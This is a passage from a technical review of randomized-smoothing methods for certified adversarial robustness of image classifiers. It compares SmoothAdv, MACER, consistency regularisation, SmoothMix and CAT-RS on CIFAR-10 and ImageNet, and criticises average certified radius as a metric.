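Extra draws help almost only at small radii. SmoothAdv's clean accuracy is 11 points lower than Gaussian augmentation's with one draw, but only 2 points lower with eight. At radius 0.75, one draw already gives nearly all of the improvement. At $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy at radius 1.75 falls from 18% with one draw to 14% with eight.

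Salman and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stronger attack that more draws produce. That fits the small radii but not the lack of progress at large ones. Another possible reason is that extra draws make the attack on each noisy copy milder. With one draw, the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for every copy, whereas with eight draws a single perturbation has to serve all eight. For perfect attacks,

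$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\delta -\log F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y\right] \;\ge\; \max_\delta \mathbb{E}\left[-\log F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y\right] \;\ge\; \max_\delta -\log G(x+\delta)_y.$$

Training with $m = 1$ minimises the left-hand side, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss of the soft smoothed classifier. This trains for more robustness than the smoothed classifier needs, which may explain the drop in clean accuracy. As $m$ grows, the training objective approaches the right-hand side.

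Because $m$ sets both the number of draws in the attack and the number of noisy copies in the weight update, some of the gain could come from training on more noisy copies of each image. A run with one draw in the attack and eight noisy copies in the update would help separate the two effects, but Salman and colleagues do not report one.

### The attack radius

A larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. These are PGD models with $T = 2$, $m = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$:

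| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 65% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 65% | 48% | 38% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 64% | 50% | 41% | 32% | 17% | 12% |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 60% | 48% | 41% | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| $\epsilon = 2$ | 52% | 45% | 41% | 38% | 28% | 23% |

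With $\epsilon = 0.25$, SmoothAdv matches the clean accuracy of Gaussian augmentation and gains 7 points at radius 0.5. With $\epsilon = 2$, it loses 13 points on clean images, but 44% of the images it classifies correctly have a certified radius of at least 1.75, compared with 8% under Gaussian augmentation. The curves for the three larger attack radii cross at a certified radius of about 0.75, at 41%.

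Raising the noise level also lowers clean accuracy and extends the certificates to larger radii. At every listed radius up to 1.75, the model trained with $\epsilon = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has higher certified accuracy than Gaussian augmentation with $\sigma = 1$, and its clean accuracy is 52% against 47%. In this range, strengthening the attack therefore works better than doubling the noise. Sampling limits the certified radius to 1.91 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so certifying larger radii requires more noise.

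On ImageNet, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 4 for PGD with $\sigma = 1$ lowered clean accuracy from 44% to 34% and raised certified accuracy at radius 3.5 from 11% to 16%.

### PGD, DDN and the number of steps

PGD normally pushes each perturbation to the full attack radius, while DDN shortens any perturbation that already fools the model, so the two attacks affect training differently. The next table compares them on CIFAR-10 with $T = 10$, $m = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 2$.

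| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| DDN | 64% | 45% | 29% | 16% | 11% |
| PGD | 49% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 23% |

Training with DDN barely reduces accuracy on clean images and moderately improves certified accuracy at every nonzero radius. PGD loses 15 points more than DDN on clean images but certifies about twice as many at radius 1.75. Changing $\epsilon$ affects DDN much less than PGD, because DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation itself and uses $\epsilon$ only as a cap. The length can reach at most 1.63 in ten steps, so a cap of 2 has no effect.

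Running PGD for more steps did not improve certified accuracy much. With $m = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 33%, 34%, 35%, 36% and 33% for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps. With $m = 8$, it was 35% after two steps and 34% after ten, although the longer attack takes 88 passes per image instead of 24. One possible reason is that the gradient changes little within such a small ball. The first step, which already reaches the edge of the ball when $T = 2$, would then achieve most of the possible increase in loss.

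DDN did benefit from more steps. In the same setting with $m = 1$, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 25% with two steps to 32% with ten. With only two steps, DDN can barely adjust the perturbation's length from its starting value of 1.

Judging by these runs, PGD with two steps and few noise draws is the better choice when compute is limited. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, two steps with two draws take 6 passes per image and give 60% accuracy on clean images, with certified accuracy of 35% at radius 1.0 and 19% at 1.75. Ten steps with eight draws take 88 passes per image, and the corresponding figures are 64%, 34% and 14%.

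On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, a single PGD step with one noise draw, which takes two passes per image, was enough to raise certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 43%. Two-step DDN preserved clean accuracy better. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 4$, it matched Gaussian augmentation's 67% clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 55%, while PGD with the same attack radius had 49% clean accuracy and 45% certified accuracy. At $\sigma = 1$, PGD had the highest certified accuracy at radius 3.5, with 16% compared with 8% for DDN and 9% for Gaussian augmentation.

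## Pre-training and self-training with unlabelled images

All the CIFAR-10 models described so far learned from the same 50,000 labelled images. That is enough for a standard network to classify about 96% of clean test images correctly, but robust networks seem to need more data. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) point out in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that an adversarially trained network can classify every attacked training image correctly and still get only 45.8% of attacked test images right. Salman and colleagues therefore gave SmoothAdv more images by pre-training on labelled images from ImageNet and self-training on unlabelled images.

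### Why robustness may need more images

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) explains the shortage with a simple problem from Schmidt and colleagues (2018). There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An "image" is a vector of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ in each coordinate, where $\|\mu\|^2 = d$. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to smoothing.) The learner averages $y_i x_i$ over $n$ labelled examples to get a vector $\theta$, and classifies a new image by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$.

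Carmon and colleagues work with perturbations bounded at each coordinate, but the calculation is shorter for an $\ell_2$ attack. Let $\rho$ be the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, in units of $\tau$. Clean accuracy is $\Phi(\rho)$, and accuracy under the best attack of length $r$ is $\Phi(\rho - r/\tau)$. With $n_0 = \tau^4/d$,

$$\rho \approx \left(\frac{n_0}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{n_0}{d}}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

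When $d$ is much larger than $n_0$, the second term has little effect at first, and $\rho$ grows like $\sqrt{n/n_0}$. So $n_0$ examples give $\rho \approx 1$ and a clean accuracy of 84%. To keep 84% accuracy under an attack of length $5\tau$, the learner needs $\rho = 6$, which takes about 36 times as many examples.

An attack that may change every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can move a point at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary. Substituting this length gives the factor in Carmon and colleagues' theorem, $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that any learning method needs at least about this many examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor, so the extra examples are not due to the averaging rule.

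Carmon and colleagues then show that the additional examples need no labels. The learner uses $n_0$ labelled images to get a first $\theta$, labels the remaining images with it, and averages again as if those labels were true. If a fraction $e$ of these pseudo-labels is wrong, the average's component along $\mu$ is multiplied by $1-2e$, while the noise still averages out. The learner therefore needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many images, or 2.2 times as many if the first classifier is 84% accurate. Irrelevant images also increase the number needed. If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled images belongs to either class, the learner needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many in total, which is four times as many when half are irrelevant.

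This is a theorem about linear classifiers and Gaussian data, so it makes a data shortage in deep networks plausible without establishing one.

### Adversarial pre-training before SmoothAdv

Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that images from another dataset can improve robustness. They trained a network adversarially on ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Under the 20-step per-pixel attack that Mądry and colleagues had used, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 87%.

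Hendrycks and colleagues got no substantial robustness from pre-training without an attack. Including classes similar to CIFAR-10's mattered much less, since removing 153 related ImageNet classes lowered a smaller network's accuracy under attack by only about one point. All of these accuracies were measured under attack, and a stronger attack, PGD with 1,000 random restarts, lowered the 57.4% to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

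Salman and colleagues adapted the recipe to smoothed classifiers:

1. Train a ResNet-110 on the reduced ImageNet with SmoothAdv for 150 epochs, using two PGD steps and one noise draw. Do this once for each of the 16 combinations of noise level and attack radius.
2. Replace the output layer, which has 1,000 classes, with a randomly initialised layer for ten classes.
3. Train all the weights on CIFAR-10 with SmoothAdv for 30 epochs, at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with 2 to 10 attack steps and 1 to 8 noise draws.

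The first stage uses ImageNet's labels, so this method needs a large labelled dataset, though not one for the target task. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so pre-training one model takes roughly 26 times as much computation as training on CIFAR-10 with the same attack. The pre-trained model can then be the starting point for many CIFAR-10 runs.

### Self-training with SmoothAdv

For self-training, Salman and colleagues used 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that also supplied CIFAR-10. Most images in that collection show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a network to tell the ten classes apart from everything else. They removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 test images and kept the 50,000 images per class with the highest scores. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer show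 neither animal.

The pseudo-labels came from an ordinary network with 96% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This network does not need to be robust, because the images it labels have not been attacked. A robust network would label them less accurately, since robust training lowers clean accuracy.

At each training step, Salman and colleagues drew a minibatch either from CIFAR-10 or from the pseudo-labelled images. They ran the usual SmoothAdv step on both kinds. For pseudo-labelled images, they used the pseudo-label as the true label and multiplied the loss by 0.1, 0.5 or 1. All these runs used PGD with a single noise draw. In a third set of experiments, they combined the two methods by self-training the ImageNet models for 30 epochs at the low learning rate.

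### What the additions gain

The table gives the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that any model in each group reached at each radius.

| Radius | SmoothAdv | With pre-training | With self-training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 38% | 38% | 40% | 37% |
| 1.25 | 33% | 34% | 34% | 33% |
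| 1.5 | 29% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| 1.75 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 18% | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| 2.25 | 16% | 16% | 17% | 16% |

Pre-training and self-training each add 7 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.25, 4 or 5 at 0.5, and at most 2 from 1.0 onwards. Salman and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which is fair up to 0.75, but most differences beyond that are a single point. Each entry is the best test-set result from a large grid of models, and nearly identical SmoothAdv runs can differ by several points. The drop from 38% to 37% at radius 1.0 when both methods are used is therefore not evidence that combining them does harm.

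This comparison puts the self-trained models at a disadvantage, because they used one noise draw while the plain SmoothAdv models used up to eight. Among plain models with one draw, the best certified accuracies are about 69%, 54%, 46% and 36% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Self-training improves on these by about 11, 9, 6 and 4 percentage points. These gains are larger than those over the plain models with up to eight draws, but they still shrink as the radius grows.

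The combined runs also used one draw, whereas pre-training alone used up to eight, which may partly explain why combining the methods added almost nothing. Another possible reason is that both methods provide much the same benefit by adding natural images for robustness training. Salman and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Why the gain fades at larger radii

The simple Gaussian problem does not explain the pattern. If extra data raises $\rho$ from $a$ to $b$, accuracy at radius $r$ rises by $\Phi(b - r/\tau) - \Phi(a - r/\tau)$. This gain is largest at $r = \tau(a+b)/2$, so it should grow with the radius up to that point.

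The noise level fits the table better. The sampling limit on the radius and the clean accuracies indicate which noise level the best models used: 0.12 for radius 0.25, 0.25 for radii 0.5 and 0.75, 0.5 for radii from 1.0 to 1.75, and 1.0 for larger radii. The gains are 7 to 8 points at noise level 0.12, 4 to 5 points at 0.25, and at most 2 points at 0.5 and 1.0.

Self-training gains 5, 2 and 1 points at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, with $\sigma = 0.25$, $0.5$ and $1$ respectively. All three certificates require the correct class to win about 97.7% of the noisy copies, so the required share of votes cannot explain why the gains shrink. A natural but unconfirmed guess is that heavier noise removes the details that extra images would teach the network to use.

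Picking the best model at each radius also hides part of the benefit. At radius 1.25, the best plain model certifies 33% of the test images and has a clean accuracy of 53%. The best self-trained model certifies 34%, but its clean accuracy is 62%. Comparing models with similar clean accuracy gives a different impression:

| Noise level | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.25 |
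|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 79% | 53% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | With self-training | 80% | 63% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 62% | 50% | 42% | 35% | 29% |
| 0.5 | With self-training | 62% | not listed | not listed | 40% | 34% |

At equal clean accuracy, self-training adds about 10 points at the lower noise level and 5 at the higher one. So extra images do help at $\sigma = 0.5$, and a user who cares about clean accuracy gains more from them than the first table indicates.

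The benefit disappears for the models that certify best at the largest radii. At a radius of 1.75, the best plain model has 53% clean and 24% certified accuracy, and the best self-trained model has 52% and 25%. At 2.25, the plain model has 44% and 16%, and the self-trained model has 42% and 17%. These models probably trained on the strongest attacks, so they may struggle to fit even their training images. More data does little for a network with that problem, although it helps one that has memorised its training set. Comparing certified accuracy on the training and test images would check this explanation, since a small gap would suggest that the network is too small for the task, but Salman and colleagues do not report that comparison.

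Pre-training also changed the training schedule, adding 150 epochs on a much larger dataset and ending with a short phase at a low learning rate. Salman and colleagues did not train a plain SmoothAdv model on CIFAR-10 alone for the same number of updates, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

### Self-training with noise but no attack

Carmon and colleagues ran a better control, for a smoothed classifier trained without any attack. Their loss combines ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image with a penalty for changing the prediction under noise:

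$$-\log F(x)_y + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(F(x) \,\|\, F(x+\varepsilon)\right)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second list of probabilities departs from the first. They set $\beta = 6$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, and used a Wide ResNet 28-10, which is larger than the network Salman and colleagues used.

Adding the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points across the radii, close to SmoothAdv's gain from the same images at this noise level. At radius 0.435, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. Certified accuracy varied by only about half a point either way over three training runs. The self-trained model got eight times as many updates, but training the model without extra images for two or four times as long brought no improvement, so for this loss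 the gain comes from the images. This makes it more likely that SmoothAdv's gain also comes from the images, though SmoothAdv could respond differently to longer training.

Further experiments by Carmon and colleagues varied the data:

- **Labels.** On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images and used pseudo-labels instead. The true labels would have added at most one point. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images were enough to match the certified accuracy of a model trained on all 50,000 labels.
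- **Relevance.** They replaced part of the selected images with random ones. With half of them relevant, the images still helped. With 20% or none relevant, certified accuracy fell below that of a model without extra data. Ordinary adversarial training suffered no such loss.
- **Amount.** 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. Carmon and colleagues warn against extrapolating, because they did not tune the training carefully for each amount. They also saw larger benefits where they demanded more robustness, as the Gaussian problem would suggest.
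- **Augmentation.** Two strong ways of altering the labelled images, Cutout and AutoAugment, did nothing for certified accuracy, although both improve ordinary accuracy.

The need for relevant unlabelled images limits the method's use on other tasks. CIFAR-10 was unusually convenient because Carmon and colleagues could search the much larger collection it came from. Someone with a specialised dataset would have to find similar images elsewhere, and carelessly chosen images could make the certificates worse.

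### The comparison at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255

An $\ell_2$ certificate also covers attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. If each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates changes by at most 2/255, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is at most $\sqrt{3072} \times 2/255 \approx 0.435$. Any image with a certified radius of at least 0.435 is safe from such attacks. Salman and colleagues used this conversion to compare their models with others, including two methods that bound a network's outputs directly and need no random sampling.

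| Method | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, best of all models | 68.2% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, with unlabelled images | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| Carmon and colleagues, labelled images only | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Convex bounds, several networks | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Convex bounds, one network | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0% | 70.2% |

Salman and colleagues took the SmoothAdv figure from the model with the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.435 out of all their models. They do not say which model this was, but it very probably used extra images. Without them, SmoothAdv reaches at most 73% at radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, and linear interpolation gives about 62% at 0.435. The same calculation for the models with extra images gives 67% to 68%, almost exactly the reported value.

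On this estimate, SmoothAdv leads Carmon and colleagues by roughly 3 points when both use only labelled images, and by 4.4 when both use extra images. Comparing 68.2% with 58.6% would credit SmoothAdv with a gain that comes partly from the extra images. Carmon and colleagues certified with 10,000 noise samples instead of 100,000, which shortens a radius of this size by about 0.01 and should lower their result by less than one point. How the reported result was selected matters more, since SmoothAdv's figure is the best of a large grid and theirs is the median of three runs with one setting. But they used a larger network, which they found adds about 2 points.

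### Pre-training on images without any labels

Newer generative models can be pre-trained without labels or adversarial attacks. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They added noise to each image, passed it through the frozen diffusion network, and trained only a small classifier on the features from one of the network's layers. This takes far less computation than adversarial training.

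The evidence for robustness is weaker than the title suggests. One CIFAR-10 classifier with a single linear layer kept 49% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 5% under AutoAttack. Another, with an attention layer and 73% clean accuracy, scored 56% under AutoAttack and 44% under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under APGD if the images are the same and the predictions are deterministic. The random noise added to each input may have disrupted the attacks, as it can with any randomised classifier. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that their models fall short of the best adversarially trained networks, and they report no certified radii.

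## Other training methods and the problem with average certified radius

SmoothAdv runs an attack before every weight update, which raises the share of noisy copies that the base classifier gets right. Later methods use other losses for the same purpose, and some use no attack. Most papers on these methods rank them by average certified radius alone, and the ranking depends heavily on the choice of that metric and on which SmoothAdv model is the baseline.

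### MACER: training on the radius itself

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius directly into the loss. They use the radius of the soft smoothed classifier $G$, because the vote that determines $g$ has no useful gradient. $G$ keeps its prediction within a distance of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\xi(x)$, where

$$\xi(x) = \Phi^{-1}\left(G(x)_y\right) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\max_{c \ne y} G(x)_c\right).$$

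The loss adds a penalty for a small radius to the cross-entropy of $G$:

$$-\log G(x)_y + \frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\,\max\left(\gamma - \xi(x),\, 0\right).$$

The penalty applies only when $G$ already classifies the image correctly. An image that $G$ gets wrong contributes only the cross-entropy term.

The cap $\gamma$ prevents exploding gradients, since the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ becomes enormous near 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues set $\gamma = 8$, which corresponds to a radius of $4\sigma$. CERTIFY with 100,000 samples cannot return more than about $3.8\sigma$, so the penalty keeps increasing an image's radius until it is about the largest that can be certified this way.

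During training, MACER estimates $G$ from 16 noise draws per image on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. Its penalty uses a softmax with sharpness $\beta = 16$, which brings $G$ closer to the vote. Salman and colleagues had wondered whether a value above 1 would help their attack. A higher value did help MACER in the CIFAR-10 runs at $\sigma = 0.25$, where results improved from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 16$ but worsened at $\beta = 64$.

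Zhai and colleagues also certified $G$. A confidence interval for averaged probabilities is looser than the Clopper–Pearson interval for votes, and the certificates for $G$ were always smaller than those for $g$. They therefore train with $G$ and certify $g$.

The average certified radius (ACR) was introduced to compare models whose accuracy curves cross. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with every misclassified image counted as zero. It also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

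### Consistency between noisy copies

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* starts from the observation that if $F$ gives the same output on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and the certificate is as large as it can be. The method adds two terms to the loss of Gaussian augmentation:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(G(x)\,\|\,F(x+\varepsilon)\right)\right] + \eta\, H\left(G(x)\right).$$

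The first term penalises noisy copies whose probabilities differ from the average. The second penalises the entropy $H$, which is high when probability is spread evenly over the classes. Without the second term, strong regularisation often pushes the predictions close to uniform, which makes them consistent but useless. Two noise draws per image are enough, so training takes about twice as much compute as Gaussian augmentation.

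This loss allows solutions that MACER's loss discourages. Suppose, with two classes, $F$ assigns the true class probability 0.6 on every noisy copy. The consistency penalty is zero, and $g$ receives the maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$. The radius of $G$ is only $0.25\sigma$, so MACER's loss would still push the confidence higher. On a sample MNIST digit, the consistency-trained network had lower but steadier confidence across noise draws than networks trained by SmoothAdv or MACER.

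Stability training, an older related method, compares each noisy prediction with the prediction on the clean image instead of with their average. It did no better than Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to about 10% when the penalty was strong. The consistency paper attributes the weak results to the added requirement that the network classify the clean image well.

### SmoothMix: adversarial images without a norm limit

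Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, kept the attack but changed what the network learns from it. They found that smoothed classifiers are too confident about adversarial images some distance from the original. For a CIFAR-10 model at $\sigma = 0.5$, the correct class received an average of 66% of the votes on clean test images. After an attack of length 5, the leading wrong class received 82%. An image with so many votes for the wrong label has a large certified ball of its own, which limits how far the correct label can extend around the original.

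SmoothMix lowers the confidence along the path between the two images:

1. Take $T$ gradient steps of length $\alpha$ from $x$ to increase the SmoothAdv objective, without pulling the image back into a ball. Call the result $\tilde x$.
2. Draw a mixing share $t$ uniformly between 0 and ½, and form the image $(1-t)\,x + t\,\tilde x$.
3. Give this image the soft label $(1-t)\,G(x) + t\,u$, where $u$ assigns equal probability to every class.
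4. Add noise and train on the mixed image with its soft label, as well as on $x$ with its true label.

The mixing share stops at one half because $\tilde x$ sometimes still shows the original class, and training the network to be uncertain there would be harmful. The attack has no explicit distance limit, but it can move at most $\alpha T$, which is 2, 4 and 8 for noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv normally uses an attack radius of 1 or 2. In MNIST experiments, adding a hard limit made the results worse, but replacing many short steps with one long step made little difference.

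An optional variant also replaces $x$ with the image after the first attack step. This adds something close to SmoothAdv with almost no extra computation, and it gave the best CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma = 0.5$ and $1.0$. With four steps and two noise draws, SmoothMix takes about 12 forward-backward passes per image, compared with 88 for the SmoothAdv setting that Jeong and colleagues used as their baseline.

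### Confidence-aware training

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) introduces CAT-RS, which uses the smoothed classifier's confidence to separate easy images from hard ones and applies a different loss to each group. This avoids training for robustness on images that the network can barely classify under noise. CAT-RS also searches for adversarial noise, but only close to the Gaussian noise vector it has drawn.

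On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, CAT-RS at $\sigma = 0.5$ raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 to 49%, from 24% with Gaussian augmentation. Clean accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. The paper reports the largest benefit at $\sigma = 1.0$, where noise makes more of the images hard to classify.

### The scores, and which SmoothAdv they refer to

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) evaluates all these methods together, mostly with models released by the methods' inventors. The table gives the ACR at each noise level.

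| Training | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 | 0.733 | 0.875 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 0.684 | 0.790 | 0.824 | 1.040 |
| MACER | 0.529 | 0.680 | 0.760 | – | – |
| Consistency | 0.547 | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.822 | 0.982 |
| SmoothMix | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 1.047 |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 | – | 1.071 |

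CAT-RS has the highest score in every column where it appears. SmoothAdv otherwise compares well, except at $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, probably because of the choice of model. The SmoothAdv entry there matches, at every radius, a model that Jeong and colleagues had used, with an attack radius of 1. Salman and colleagues released a better model with an attack radius of 2, which scores 0.717 in the consistency paper. That score is level with consistency regularisation but below SmoothMix and CAT-RS.

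The choice of baseline also affects the comparisons in the original papers. Jeong and colleagues compared SmoothMix with a SmoothAdv model that used ten steps, eight draws and an attack radius of 1 at every noise level. At $\sigma = 1.0$, that model scored 0.660 and SmoothMix scored 0.773. The best released SmoothAdv model scores 0.785, which reverses the ranking.

Zhai and colleagues chose a stronger baseline, the released SmoothAdv model with the highest ACR at each noise level. MACER still had a higher ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels (0.556 against 0.538, 0.726 against 0.709 and 0.792 against 0.787). But *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* found that these figures came from only 500 consecutive test images. On the full test set of 10,000, the best SmoothAdv models had a higher ACR than the released MACER models at every noise level (0.544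 against 0.531, 0.717 against 0.691 and 0.785 against 0.744).

An ACR measured on 500 images at $\sigma = 0.25$ has a standard error of about 0.017, nearly as large as MACER's reported lead, although testing both models on the same images cancels part of this error. The consistency and SmoothMix papers also report ImageNet results on 500 images, where the standard error at $\sigma = 1.0$ is about 0.07. SmoothMix's lead of 0.007 over SmoothAdv in that setting is too small to show that SmoothMix is better.

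Zhai and colleagues report similarly small ImageNet leads for MACER in average certified radius, such as 0.831 against SmoothAdv's 0.815 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The accuracies at individual radii differ much more. MACER classified 64% of clean images correctly and SmoothAdv 54%, but at radius 1.5 MACER certified 31% and SmoothAdv 37%.

Combining consistency regularisation with SmoothAdv raised the ACR on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1.0$ from 0.785 to 0.816, the same as the later result of CAT-RS. On two smaller networks at $\sigma = 0.5$, consistency regularisation alone scored slightly below SmoothAdv, so its advantage on the usual ResNet-110 may not carry over to other architectures.

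### Training time

The hours below come from two papers that used different graphics cards, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Gaussian augmentation | SmoothAdv | MACER | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise level 0.25 (Zhai and colleagues) | 1.3 | 82.9 | 61.6 | – |
| ImageNet, noise level 0.25 (Zhai and colleagues) | 53.9 | 193.1 | 117.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, noise level 0.5 (consistency paper) | 4.6 | 23.1 | 14.1 | 8.7 |

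MACER's 61.6 hours of training covered 440 epochs. Zhai and colleagues also trained it for 150 epochs, the same number as SmoothAdv. This took 21 hours and gave an ACR of 0.531, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.538 on the same test images. At $\sigma = 0.5$, MACER's ACR after 150 epochs was 0.712 and SmoothAdv's was 0.709.

In both papers, the alternatives train faster than the SmoothAdv models, but those models were chosen for their scores, not their speed. The first row uses ten attack steps and eight noise draws, the most computationally demanding setting that Salman and colleagues tried. Two steps with two draws need about a fifteenth as many passes, which would take roughly six hours on the same card. The certified accuracies of the model trained this way imply an ACR of about 0.52. MACER is not clearly faster than this setting, but consistency regularisation still is, because it needs only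 two passes per image.

### Why ACR favours easy images

At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, consistency regularisation has an ACR of 0.720 and the best released SmoothAdv model has 0.717. The consistency-regularised model classifies 64% of clean images correctly and certifies 16% at radius 1.75, while the SmoothAdv model classifies 53% correctly and certifies 24%. The ACR does not help a user choose between them, because the choice depends on whether the user cares more about ordinary accuracy or robustness to large perturbations.

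Sun and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond lost detail, because the average gives very unequal weight to equal improvements in $p_A$. From here on, $p_A$ means the share of noisy copies that $f$ labels correctly. Since $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the radius grows as follows:

| Change in $p_A$ | Change in radius | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.49 | $0$ to $0$ | $0$ |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | $0$ to $0.25\sigma$ | $0.25\sigma$ |
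| 0.90 to 0.99 | $1.28\sigma$ to $2.33\sigma$ | $1.04\sigma$ |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | $2.33\sigma$ to $3.09\sigma$ | $0.76\sigma$ |

Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its certified radius by $0.76\sigma$. This adds three times as much to the ACR as raising $p_A$ from 0.5 to 0.6 on an image near the decision boundary. From 0.5, $p_A$ would have to rise to about 0.78 for the same $0.76\sigma$ gain. The slope of the radius with respect to $p_A$ is $\sigma/\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This slope is about $2.5\sigma$ at $p_A = 0.5$ and about $3{,}600\sigma$ at the highest $p_A$ that 100,000 samples can establish.

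These slopes do not measure how hard each improvement is to achieve, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing 90% of the remaining errors. The steepness also comes from the certificate, not the ACR. At $\sigma = 0.5$, an image needs $p_A$ of at least 0.9987 for a radius of 1.5, so any method that aims at large radii has to work on votes that are already nearly unanimous. The ACR adds the assumption that a gain in radius is worth the same to the user wherever it occurs.

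Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier, one that always returns the same class, can reach any average certified radius (ACR), given enough samples. It is right on every image of that class, with $p_A = 1$, and the certified radius for unanimous votes grows without limit as the number of samples $n$ increases.

Suppose two classes are equally common, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. One classifier always predicts the same class. The other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version makes no mistakes. Sun and colleagues computed the first three rows of the table, and the last follows from the same formula.

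| Samples per image | ACR, constant answer | ACR, $p_A = 0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.90 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice as the sample size grows. With the usual 100,000 samples, the classifier that misclassifies half of all images scores 50% higher.

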